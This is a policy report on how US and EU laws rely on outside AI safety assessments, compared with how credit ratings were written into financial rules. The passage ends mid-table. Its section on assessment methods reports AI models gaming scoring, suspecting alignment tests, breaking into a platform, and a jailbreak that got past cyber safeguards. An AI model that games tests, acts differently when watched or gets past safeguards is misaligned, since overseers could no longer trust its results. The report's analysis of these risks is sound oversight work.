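# Writing third-party AI safety assessments into law: the risks of regulatory reliance and the precedent of credit ratings

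## What outside assessments are and how a law can rely on them

An outside assessment is an examination of an AI system or its developer by a separate organization. Developers of the most capable systems have arranged such assessments voluntarily since about 2023. Legislators in the United States and Europe are now giving them legal effect, so that a favorable report can change what a developer may sell or whom it must compensate. Financial regulators did much the same with credit ratings in the twentieth century, and several governments began to undo this after the 2008 financial crisis.

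This report uses the following hypothetical case throughout. A developer builds a model that can write and run computer code. It pays an outside assessor to examine the model, and the assessor reports that it found no unacceptable risk. The developer releases the model. Some months later, a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's computers, which delays an urgent operation, and the patient suffers a permanent injury. She never used the model, signed no agreement with the developer or the assessor, and had no say in who examined the model or how. Whether she can recover compensation, and from whom, depends partly on what the assessor did and partly on what legal effect the report has.

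### Who the assessors are

The best-known nonprofit assessor is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR is funded mainly by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it relies heavily on free access to their models. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, so the paid assessor in the hospital case does not depict METR.

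Apollo Research, which specializes in testing whether models scheme against their developers or users, also began as a nonprofit project. But in January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It had raised money from investors and was building a product business, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents.

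Commercial auditors are a more varied group. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), specialist AI auditors such as BABL AI and Holistic AI, security firms and law firms. Accountants know how to check a company's conduct against a document, but eliciting dangerous capabilities from a model takes different skills, which is presumably why the paper's more ambitious option pairs an accounting firm with an evaluation firm such as METR.

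Governments also test models themselves, mainly through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that both have found problems in models before release, which developers then fixed. They still want private organizations to do most of the auditing, under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep pace with the technology. The argument is persuasive, though several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that would gain from a larger market for audits.

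### What "no unacceptable risk" could mean

The terms for outside assessments have no settled meanings. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complained that people use "auditing", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably. The developer OpenAI has changed its own usage. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third-party assessments" to mean evaluations of models. Six months later, its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats an evaluation as one test within an assessment, which is a broader judgment that may also draw on documents and interviews. METR once had to explain publicly that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. If a statute requires "an assessment" without defining the word, a developer might satisfy it with a single test.

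At least four different activities could lie behind the assessor's sentence in the hospital case.

**Capability tests.** The assessor may have measured what the model can do, for instance whether it can find and exploit a weakness in a network like the hospital's. Testers set tasks, run the model on them and score the results. Success is good evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks it, because performance also depends on the tools, memory and instructions around the model (the harness) and on how much computation the testers allow. OpenAI cites an experiment in which the UK institute ran models against simulated networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit tried. OpenAI advises reporting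 such a score as a lower bound.

Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had gamed the scoring on some tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those were excluded. Behavior in a test also may not carry over to ordinary use. When Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions, the model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples Apollo found signs that the model suspected an alignment test.

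Governments have begun to standardize the procedure for outside assessments. Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, back its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. The guide covers how to choose and run an automated test but expressly leaves out how to interpret the results, which is most of the problem for a legislator.

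In a **safeguard test**, the assessor attacks the filters, monitors and trained refusals meant to stop criminals from using the model's capabilities. The UK institute's testers did this to GPT-5.5 and found a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden material across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. A successful attack proves that the safeguard can fail. If no attack succeeds, the assessor has learned only that the safeguard withstood these testers, with their skills, time and money. A more patient attacker, such as the criminal in the hospital case, could still get past it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, concedes that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when many more people are trying.

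**Compliance audits.** Many developers have published safety frameworks, documents that commit them to testing for certain dangers and taking certain precautions. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 such companies in May 2025. An auditor can read internal records, interview staff and inspect systems to find out whether a company kept its commitments, and employees may tell an outsider things they have not told their managers. The audit cannot establish whether the commitments were adequate, which Homewood and colleagues treat as a separate question that needs a different review. If a developer's framework does not cover attacks on hospitals, the company can comply with it fully even when such an attack injures a patient. Used alone, compliance audits also give developers an incentive to promise less.

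**Overall risk judgments.** An assessor may instead weigh all the available evidence and give an opinion on the remaining danger. METR (2026) did this in March, when it reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It said its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. An assessor who reports before release, as in the hospital case, doesn't have this evidence.

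An outside assessor can accept a developer's conclusion without accepting its argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the same model posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It criticized a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field persuaded it to accept the conclusion.

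Judging a risk acceptable takes more than a forecast that it is low. Someone must also weigh the danger to people like the patient against the benefits to everyone else, which no test can do. In most industries, legislatures, regulators and courts make that judgment.

On the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a useful distinction between generating facts and analyzing evidence, and doubts that the same organizations should do both. Capability and safeguard tests mostly generate facts. An overall judgment is analysis, and it often rests on facts that the assessor is not allowed to publish, so readers have to trust the conclusion. This is true to some extent of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could withhold their non-public information from the published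 version, and METR flagged a redaction only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

All of these activities share two weaknesses. The results become outdated because developers keep changing their systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Testing the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research argues that such testing could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

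The other weakness is that assessors depend on what the developer tells them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out material deception by the audited company only at the highest level. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

### Credit ratings and the appeal of a borrowed judgment

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full and on time, expressed as a letter grade from AAA for the safest bonds to D for those in default. Investors used ratings first. US regulators began using them in the 1930s to keep banks, and later brokers, insurers and money market funds, from taking reckless risks. The regulators lacked the staff to grade thousands of bonds themselves, but the agencies had already done the grading, so a rule could bar a bank from buying bonds below a certain letter. The Financial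 Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, later described ratings used this way as "hard-wired" into the rules. Of the four kinds of AI assessment, the overall risk judgment comes closest to a rating. Both are opinions about the future, and a lawmaker can easily attach consequences to either once somebody has reduced it to a grade or a pass.

### From disclosure to deference

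In the hospital case, the patient would probably sue for negligence, the ordinary legal claim for harm caused by carelessness. She would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care (an obligation to take reasonable precautions against injuring people in her position), that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her injury. Reasonable care does not require perfect safety, so a developer that took sensible precautions may owe her nothing even though its model contributed to her injury.

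Nobody yet knows exactly what reasonable care requires of companies that build or use advanced AI, which is much of the reason assessments appeal to both lawmakers and industry. Brundage and colleagues argue that businesses adopting a model could use a credible audit to show in advance that they had acted carefully, instead of waiting for a lawsuit to find out. Developers could also use an audit as evidence in court. A law can give an assessment much more or much less weight than this.

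| Form of reliance | Invented example | Who judges whether the developer was careful enough |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer must publish whether an outside assessor examined the model. | Regulators and courts |
| Duty to obtain an assessment | The developer must commission an assessment every year and send the regulator the report, good or bad. | Regulators and courts |
| Admission as evidence | The developer shows the report to the jury, which may believe it or not. | The court, with the report as one exhibit |
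| Rebuttable presumption | Because the model passed, the court assumes reasonable care unless the patient disproves it. | The assessor, unless the patient overcomes the result |
| Safe harbor | Because the model passed, the patient recovers nothing, even if she can prove carelessness. | The assessor |
| Certificate required for sale | Nobody may sell the model until an approved assessor certifies it. | The assessor before sale; possibly a court after harm |

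The rows are not quite a ladder. A certificate controls entry to the market and may leave the patient's lawsuit untouched, while a safe harbor can wipe out the lawsuit and leave developers free to sell without any assessment at all. Safe harbors also vary in what they demand. Some might require a passing result, others only that the developer hired a qualified assessor and acted on its recommendations. (Brundage and colleagues use the same term for something else, legal protection for good-faith auditors and researchers.)

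The effect of the presumption of care depends on what the patient must show to rebut it. She already has to prove carelessness in a negligence case, so the presumption changes little if ordinary evidence of carelessness is enough. If she must produce unusually strong proof, or show that the developer misled the assessor, the presumption comes close to a safe harbor, particularly since the developer and the assessor hold most of the relevant evidence.

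The top and bottom halves of the table differ in whether they involve deference, a rule under which the assessor's result settles, or helps to settle, a question that a regulator or court would otherwise decide. A duty to be audited involves no deference, because the developer breaks the law by failing to obtain the report but gains no legal protection from a favorable one. Evidence in court is a borderline case, because a jury that cannot follow a technical report may defer to it in practice.

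METR's May review of Anthropic's report illustrates the difference. METR accepted the report's conclusion but rejected the evidence offered for it. Under a duty to be audited, a regulator would receive the full review, could see both judgments, and could demand a better survey. Under a presumption or a safe harbor, the legal consequence either applies or does not, so somebody would have to decide whether such a mixed review counted as a pass.

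Most objections to legal reliance are objections to deference. Critics fear that developers will shop for the assessor most likely to pass them, that everyone will share one assessor's blind spots, and that people like the patient will have no one to hold responsible. These concerns grow as a pass carries more legal weight. A law that only requires developers to be audited still has problems, because it guarantees assessors customers whether or not their work is good, and developers will want flattering reports for the sake of their reputations. But a regulator who distrusts a report can still act on that distrust, and the patient's lawyer can argue carelessness as if there were no report.

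## How AI laws and bills use outside assessments

American laws and bills on advanced AI mostly use outside assessments in limited ways. Some require developers to disclose or obtain them, and others let courts consider them. An early version of California's SB 813 would have gone further by creating a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but legislators removed it before the governor signed the bill in September 2026. The European Union goes further and will require some AI products to have a certificate from an outside body before anyone can sell them there.

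### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, defined as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish how much outside evaluators were involved.

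The law does not require anyone to hire these evaluators, and a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider examined its model. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that AI changes too quickly for legislators to know which precautions to require, so a first law should make companies produce evidence and give government bodies the means to check it. They add that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI.

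New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), as amended, works much like SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither act requires annual outside audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Disclosure can only help the patient in the hospital case. Her lawyer could compare what the developer published with what it did, and argue that any gap shows carelessness.

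### An audit duty in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Large developers must retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin only on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so no developer has had to commission an audit under it yet.

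These audits check whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. The act requires the framework to address certain subjects, including catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and internal governance, but a developer can still address a subject with a weak promise and keep it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as part of a move from transparency to verification. That description is fair but incomplete, because the auditor verifies the developer's conduct against a document the developer wrote.

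A developer that passes apparently gains nothing in law beyond having met the duty. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* lists rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results, but no protection from lawsuits or regulators. The coalition is an advocacy group, and its staff offered input on the Illinois bill. On that account, SB 315 involves no deference, and the patient might find something useful in the published report.

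### How SB 813 lost its presumption

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have gone much further by having the state's Attorney General designate private organizations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications. Each organization applying for designation would have needed a plan for keeping the risks of whatever it certified at an acceptable level, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act autonomously or escape. According to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer sued for personal injury or property damage had exercised reasonable care if the model was certified at the time of the injury.

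The presumption would have put our patient at a disadvantage from the start of her case, although the timing rule could have helped her a little. The developer would have lost the presumption if the certifier had withdrawn its certificate in the months between the model's release and the attack on the hospital. But a certifier that missed the problem at release would have had to notice it later, without an injury to alert it.

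Legislators rewrote SB 813 several times. One version moved the work to a new state commission, renamed the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs), and removed the presumption, which did not return. The final version gave the commission's tasks to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, instead. The state senate agreed to the last changes by 37 votes to 0 on August 30, and the governor signed the bill on September 9, 2026. Some commentary from July 2026 treats the bill as failed and is now out of date.

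GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them, for instance for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or cybersecurity lapses. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each designated IVO then reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods.

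The act expressly limits the legal weight of these standards and assessments. Developers do not have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate a model in California. Nothing in the act amounts to a state endorsement of any AI system, and the agency must post a prominent statement on its website that publishing criteria is not an endorsement. Failing to follow one of the standards does not by itself make anyone liable.

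The remaining provision concerns lawsuits over harm from AI. The fact that someone performed an audit in accordance with a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". To be relevant, evidence need only make some disputed point more or less likely, and a judge can normally still exclude it if it would confuse or mislead the jury. The words "not conclusive" rule out a safe harbor but not a rebuttable presumption, which is not conclusive either. However, the act creates none, and a developer would struggle to persuade a court to restore one that legislators had deleted.

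The wording gives weight to the fact that an audit took place, whatever the auditor found. It also depends on which standard the auditor followed, so an auditor without IVO status might qualify. A developer could show the jury that it submitted to a recognized audit, but the patient could use the same audit against the developer if the auditor had warned about attacks on hospitals and the developer did nothing.

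An audit might also have little to do with the injury. The act defines a "covered AI audit" as an examination of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That is much narrower than a judgment about whether a model is dangerous. The provision on lawsuits, however, refers only to "an audit", so it may cover other kinds of audit.

AB 1405, a companion to SB 813, became law the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The Transparency Coalition says it establishes a state registry of AI auditors and prohibits anyone who has not registered from offering or conducting an AI audit. California therefore requires auditors to register but does not require developers to have audits. For an auditor to gain IVO status, the agency must also find that it has demonstrated expertise in assessing risk.

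SB 813 should take effect on January 1, 2027, because California statutes usually take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them and the bill sets no other date. Auditors may have to wait another year before they can apply for IVO status, because the agency has until 2028 to write the application requirements.

### Connecticut's certificates in court

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) creates a pilot program, in Section 33, that runs from July 1, 2027 to June 30, 2030. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), and developers can volunteer to have their models verified. Governor Ned Lamont signed the act on May 14, 2026, according to the auditing firm BABL AI.

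An applicant for IVO status chooses which risks it will verify against. For each risk, it proposes a definition of an acceptable level, measurable targets, and a method for checking whether verified models meet those targets. The department then settles the scope of the IVO's work in a memorandum of understanding. Private applicants are therefore the first to propose how much risk is acceptable, and whether the state challenges their proposals will depend on how much expertise a consumer protection department has.

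Under the act, a judge may admit evidence of verification only in a private party's lawsuit over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model, and only if the lawsuit relates to a specific harm or risk within the verification's state-approved scope. In the hospital case, the jury could hear about the certificate if the IVO had verified the model against cyberattacks, but not if it had verified the model only against privacy harms. This limit seems sensible because a developer could otherwise present a certificate for one danger as proof that it was careful in general.

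A developer cannot use the certificate as evidence when the Attorney General or a state agency brings an enforcement action, and verification creates no "presumption, inference or defense in any such action". "Any such action" most naturally refers to those enforcement actions, so a jury in a private lawsuit may presumably still infer some care from a certificate, since there would otherwise be little point in showing it to them. But the act creates no presumption in private lawsuits, so the patient has to prove carelessness, as she would without the pilot.

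A developer loses the benefit of the rule if it acted wilfully, wantonly or recklessly, misled the IVO about something material, or failed to carry out a corrective action that the IVO required. Read literally, this awkwardly drafted exception removes the entire rule, including the ban on using certificates against the state, and so would reward a reckless developer. Courts will surely avoid that reading, but they will have more trouble with the order of events at trial. The judge would need some view of whether the developer was reckless before deciding whether the jury can see the certificate, and recklessness may be the main issue in dispute.

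The commissioner may revoke an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the type of harm the program is meant to prevent and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. IVOs must also reassess a model after material changes to its training data, deployment context or intended use. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after it starts.

Lawmakers also put an IVO pilot into a second bill, House Bill 5222, which became the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). Fathom, an organization that promotes the IVO model, announced the bill's passage. Readers relying on the exact wording may want to read both acts together. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for IVOs, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators there to consider a bill in early 2027.

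### The federal FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American scheme exists only as a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, with four colleagues from both parties. They developed it as part of a wider proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

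The bill is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and lists no further action. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

**Who is covered.** The bill uses the same computing threshold as California and bases developers' duties on their size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would also need a published safety framework and an annual compliance audit, much as in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion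 in AI development spending over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to assess it continuously.

The compliance audit would have a firmer basis than the one in Illinois, because an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements that companies' frameworks had to meet.

The IVO's task is much more ambitious. It would have to judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of both. A private assessor would therefore be the first to weigh the benefits against the risks, which public bodies usually do.

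A catastrophic risk, for this purpose, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An attack on a hospital could cause that much harm, but the attack in our example injured one patient. A court could learn little from a favorable report on catastrophic risk about whether the developer took care to prevent smaller crimes.

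**Licensing.** An organization applying to be an IVO would submit a plan covering its tests and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrective action, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. Read literally, this standard is nearly impossible to meet, because no method of assessment can ensure that a model is safe. The Under Secretary would have to interpret it loosely or license nobody. If nobody were licensed, very large developers would have no duty to hire an IVO, because that duty begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with capacity to take on the work.

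The IVO would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft the government had never seen or hide a bad result. Each report would have to identify any failures and recommend corrective actions. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about them, and the IVO would have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the government a summary of the findings with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

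Because assessments can quickly become outdated, the bill would also require an IVO to report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, whether because of new information or a change to the model. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether someone else can reproduce the findings.

The bill requires a developer to respond to recommendations and penalizes it by up to $1 million a day for failing to respond or for misrepresenting material facts, but it does not expressly require the developer to carry the recommendations out. It directs the Under Secretary to make rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so the strength of the system would depend heavily on those unwritten rules.

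The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license on certain findings, among them that its plan was misleading, that it had lost its independence, that new technology had made its methods obsolete, or that models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation. An IVO could avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. IVOs would therefore have a reason to put their concerns in writing, which would help offset the wish to please clients. But they may also produce long lists of defensive recommendations, which developers will learn to skim.

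**Referrals and emergency orders.** If an IVO determined that a model's failings posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would lapse within 45 days. Before issuing one, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

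The Secretary would not formally have to defer to the IVO, and could issue an order without a referral or despite a favorable IVO report. In practice, the Secretary would often depend on the IVO to raise the alarm, since the IVO has the access and the staff. If the IVO wrongly saw no danger, it would make no referral. That mistake would matter more because this procedure would be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

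None of the bill's nine sections gives a developer that passes an audit or an IVO assessment a presumption, a safe harbor or any other defense in a lawsuit. The bill shields only the licensed assessor from lawsuits. It requires developers to obtain assessments and backs that duty with an emergency power, but a developer doesn't need a favorable report before releasing a model. A court would decide for itself what a favorable report proves about the developer's care.

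**Preemption of state law.** Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. This is plainly aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A state might argue that the duties in its existing laws are not "new", but that argument is harder to make because the ban also covers enforcement.

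The bill would probably leave other state laws in force. SB 813 and the Connecticut pilot do not require developers to be audited, and AB 1405 regulates auditors. The bill also preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, such as negligence law. The patient could still sue the developer in state court, where that state's rules on evidence and presumptions would ordinarily determine how much an assessment counted.

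Lawyers disagree about how much the existing state laws differ. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Illinois's law clearly differs from the other two at least on outside audits.

### Certificates and standards in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires an outside body's approval before sale, but only for some products. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are parts of products that EU law already regulates for safety, such as medical devices. Others are for sensitive uses listed in an annex to the act, such as screening job applicants, grading students or identifying people by their faces. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system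 meets the act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity.

Under Article 43, the provider carries out this assessment itself for nearly all the listed uses, including recruitment and education. An outside organization takes part mainly in two situations. The first is for regulated products, which follow the procedure that already applied to them. For riskier medical devices, that procedure involves a notified body, an organization that an EU member state has designated to check products before sale. The second is for biometric systems, which need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied the relevant technical standards, in which case it may carry out the assessment itself.

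The notified body examines the provider's technical documentation and quality management, and can demand further tests. If it refuses a certificate, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system. A certificate lasts up to four years for the listed uses and five years for regulated products. That is a long time given how quickly AI assessments become outdated, although a substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment.

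This is real deference, since a private organization often decides whether a product reaches the market, but it applies only to market entry. National authorities can order corrective measures even against a system that complies with the act, if they find that it presents a risk. The act leaves compensation for injured people to other laws.

Technical standards involve a different kind of deference. European standards organizations write them at the Commission's request, and they become "harmonized" standards when the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's official journal. Article 40 gives a system that follows such a standard a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They are relying on the people who wrote the standard, possibly without any outsider having examined the system. For a biometric system, following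 the standards can remove the need for an outside assessment.

Despite the similar name, this presumption differs from the one in the 2025 version of California's SB 813. The bill would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care toward an injured person, whereas the EU presumes that a product meets the AI Act. Article 42 of the act is a little closer to the bill because it attaches a presumption to a certificate. A high-risk system certified under an official EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the act's cybersecurity requirements, so far as the certificate covers them. This presumption still concerns compliance with the act, not the outcome of a negligence case.

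None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Delays in writing the harmonized standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the change, which shows how much the system depends on those standards.

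The model in the hospital case would probably fall outside the high-risk rules anyway. A model that can write and run code for many purposes is a general-purpose AI model, and a separate chapter of the act has applied to these since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones, classed as models with systemic risk, must evaluate them and test them against attack, but may do this themselves.

The general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, requires more of the companies that choose to sign it. Alongside their own tests, signatories commit to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they look for evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fail to appoint any. In the second case, they must take the extra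 uncertainty into account when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Few organizations can do this work, and a rule without the second exception might have pushed developers toward unqualified evaluators.

Signing the code gives a company a recognized way to demonstrate compliance with the act, but it does not create a presumption of conformity. Under Article 55, only compliance with harmonized standards does that, and none exist yet for these models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine their developers, and it takes commitments under the code into account when setting fines. A favorable outside evaluation is therefore evidence for the Commission to consider, but it does not establish compliance.

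### The instruments compared

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Favorable result" means a clean audit, a passed assessment or a certificate, depending on the law.

| Instrument | Status | Must the developer obtain an outside assessment? | Effect of a favorable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | No, but it must disclose how far outsiders took part | None specified |
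| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | No annual audit | None specified |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from January 1, 2028 | Yes, an annual compliance audit for large developers | Meets the audit duty; no reported protection from lawsuits |
| California SB 813, 2025 version | Superseded | No | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in injury and property lawsuits |
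| California SB 813, as signed | Enacted September 9, 2026; IVO criteria due by January 1, 2028 | No | The fact of an audit is relevant evidence, but not conclusive |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 9, 2026 | No; it requires auditors to register | None reported |
| Connecticut IVO pilot | Enacted; runs July 1, 2027 to June 30, 2030 | No | Admissible in private injury and property lawsuits within the approved scope; no use against the state |
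| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill; not law | Yes: an annual audit for large developers, plus continuous IVO assessment for very large ones | No defense for the developer; the government may still restrict the model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Enacted; requirements apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | For some products and biometric systems | Access to the market; authorities may still intervene |
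| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Not under the act; signatories to the code commit to it, with exceptions | Evidence of compliance, without a presumption |

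## How writing credit ratings into law changed what the agencies sold

American legislators have so far given outside assessments of AI little binding force. Credit ratings also entered the law in small steps, and more than seventy years passed between the first rule and the crash of 2008. John Moody began publishing letter grades for railroad bonds in 1909, and for two decades investors were free to ignore them. By the end of the century, American regulators had written such grades into hundreds of rules. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that these rules had moved the agencies from selling information about bonds to selling legal permission.

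### How ratings entered the law

The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, issued the first formal rule based on credit ratings in 1931. Banks could keep bonds rated BBB or better on their books at cost, but had to write off part of the value of lower-rated bonds. In 1936 the Comptroller barred banks from buying "distinctly and predominantly speculative" bonds, as defined by "recognized rating manuals". This excluded more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bonds.

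Bankers protested, and the Missouri Bankers Association called the delegation to private agencies "wholly unwarranted by their records in the past". Other critics predicted that banks would buy any bond with a good grade and stop worrying about it. The Comptroller answered that each bank's directors were still responsible for its investments and could not meet that duty just by looking up a rating. But the rule barred only bonds below the required grade, so a bank could buy any bond that met it without thinking and still comply. According to Partnoy, the agencies had previously graded bonds after issue, but borrowers now wanted the grade beforehand because hardly any bank would buy a bond rated below BBB.

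The 1930s rules named no agencies, so a newcomer with a respected manual could compete. That changed in 1975, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its net capital rule, which requires a broker to hold enough liquid assets to pay its customers if it fails. When counting those assets, the broker deducts a percentage of each security's market value, known as a haircut, in case the price drops. The rule allowed smaller haircuts on bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO), a term the SEC did not define. The SEC accepted the established agencies and admitted few others, and after mergers only Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch were left at the end of 2000.

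Banking, insurance, pension and housing regulators also adopted the NRSRO category. By 1999, Partnoy had found more than 1,000 references to NRSROs in a single database of securities regulation.

State insurance regulators used ratings to decide how much capital, or money of its own, an insurer had to keep to cover losses. The table shows how much capital an insurer with $100 million of one company's bonds would need under the factors that Partnoy reports.

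| Rating of the bonds | Capital factor | Capital the insurer needed |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to A- | 0.3% | $300,000 |
| BBB+ to BBB- | 1% | $1 million |
| BB+ to BB- | 2% | $2 million |
| B+ to B- | 4.5% | $4.5 million |
| CCC+ to C- | 10% | $10 million |
| D | 30% | $30 million |

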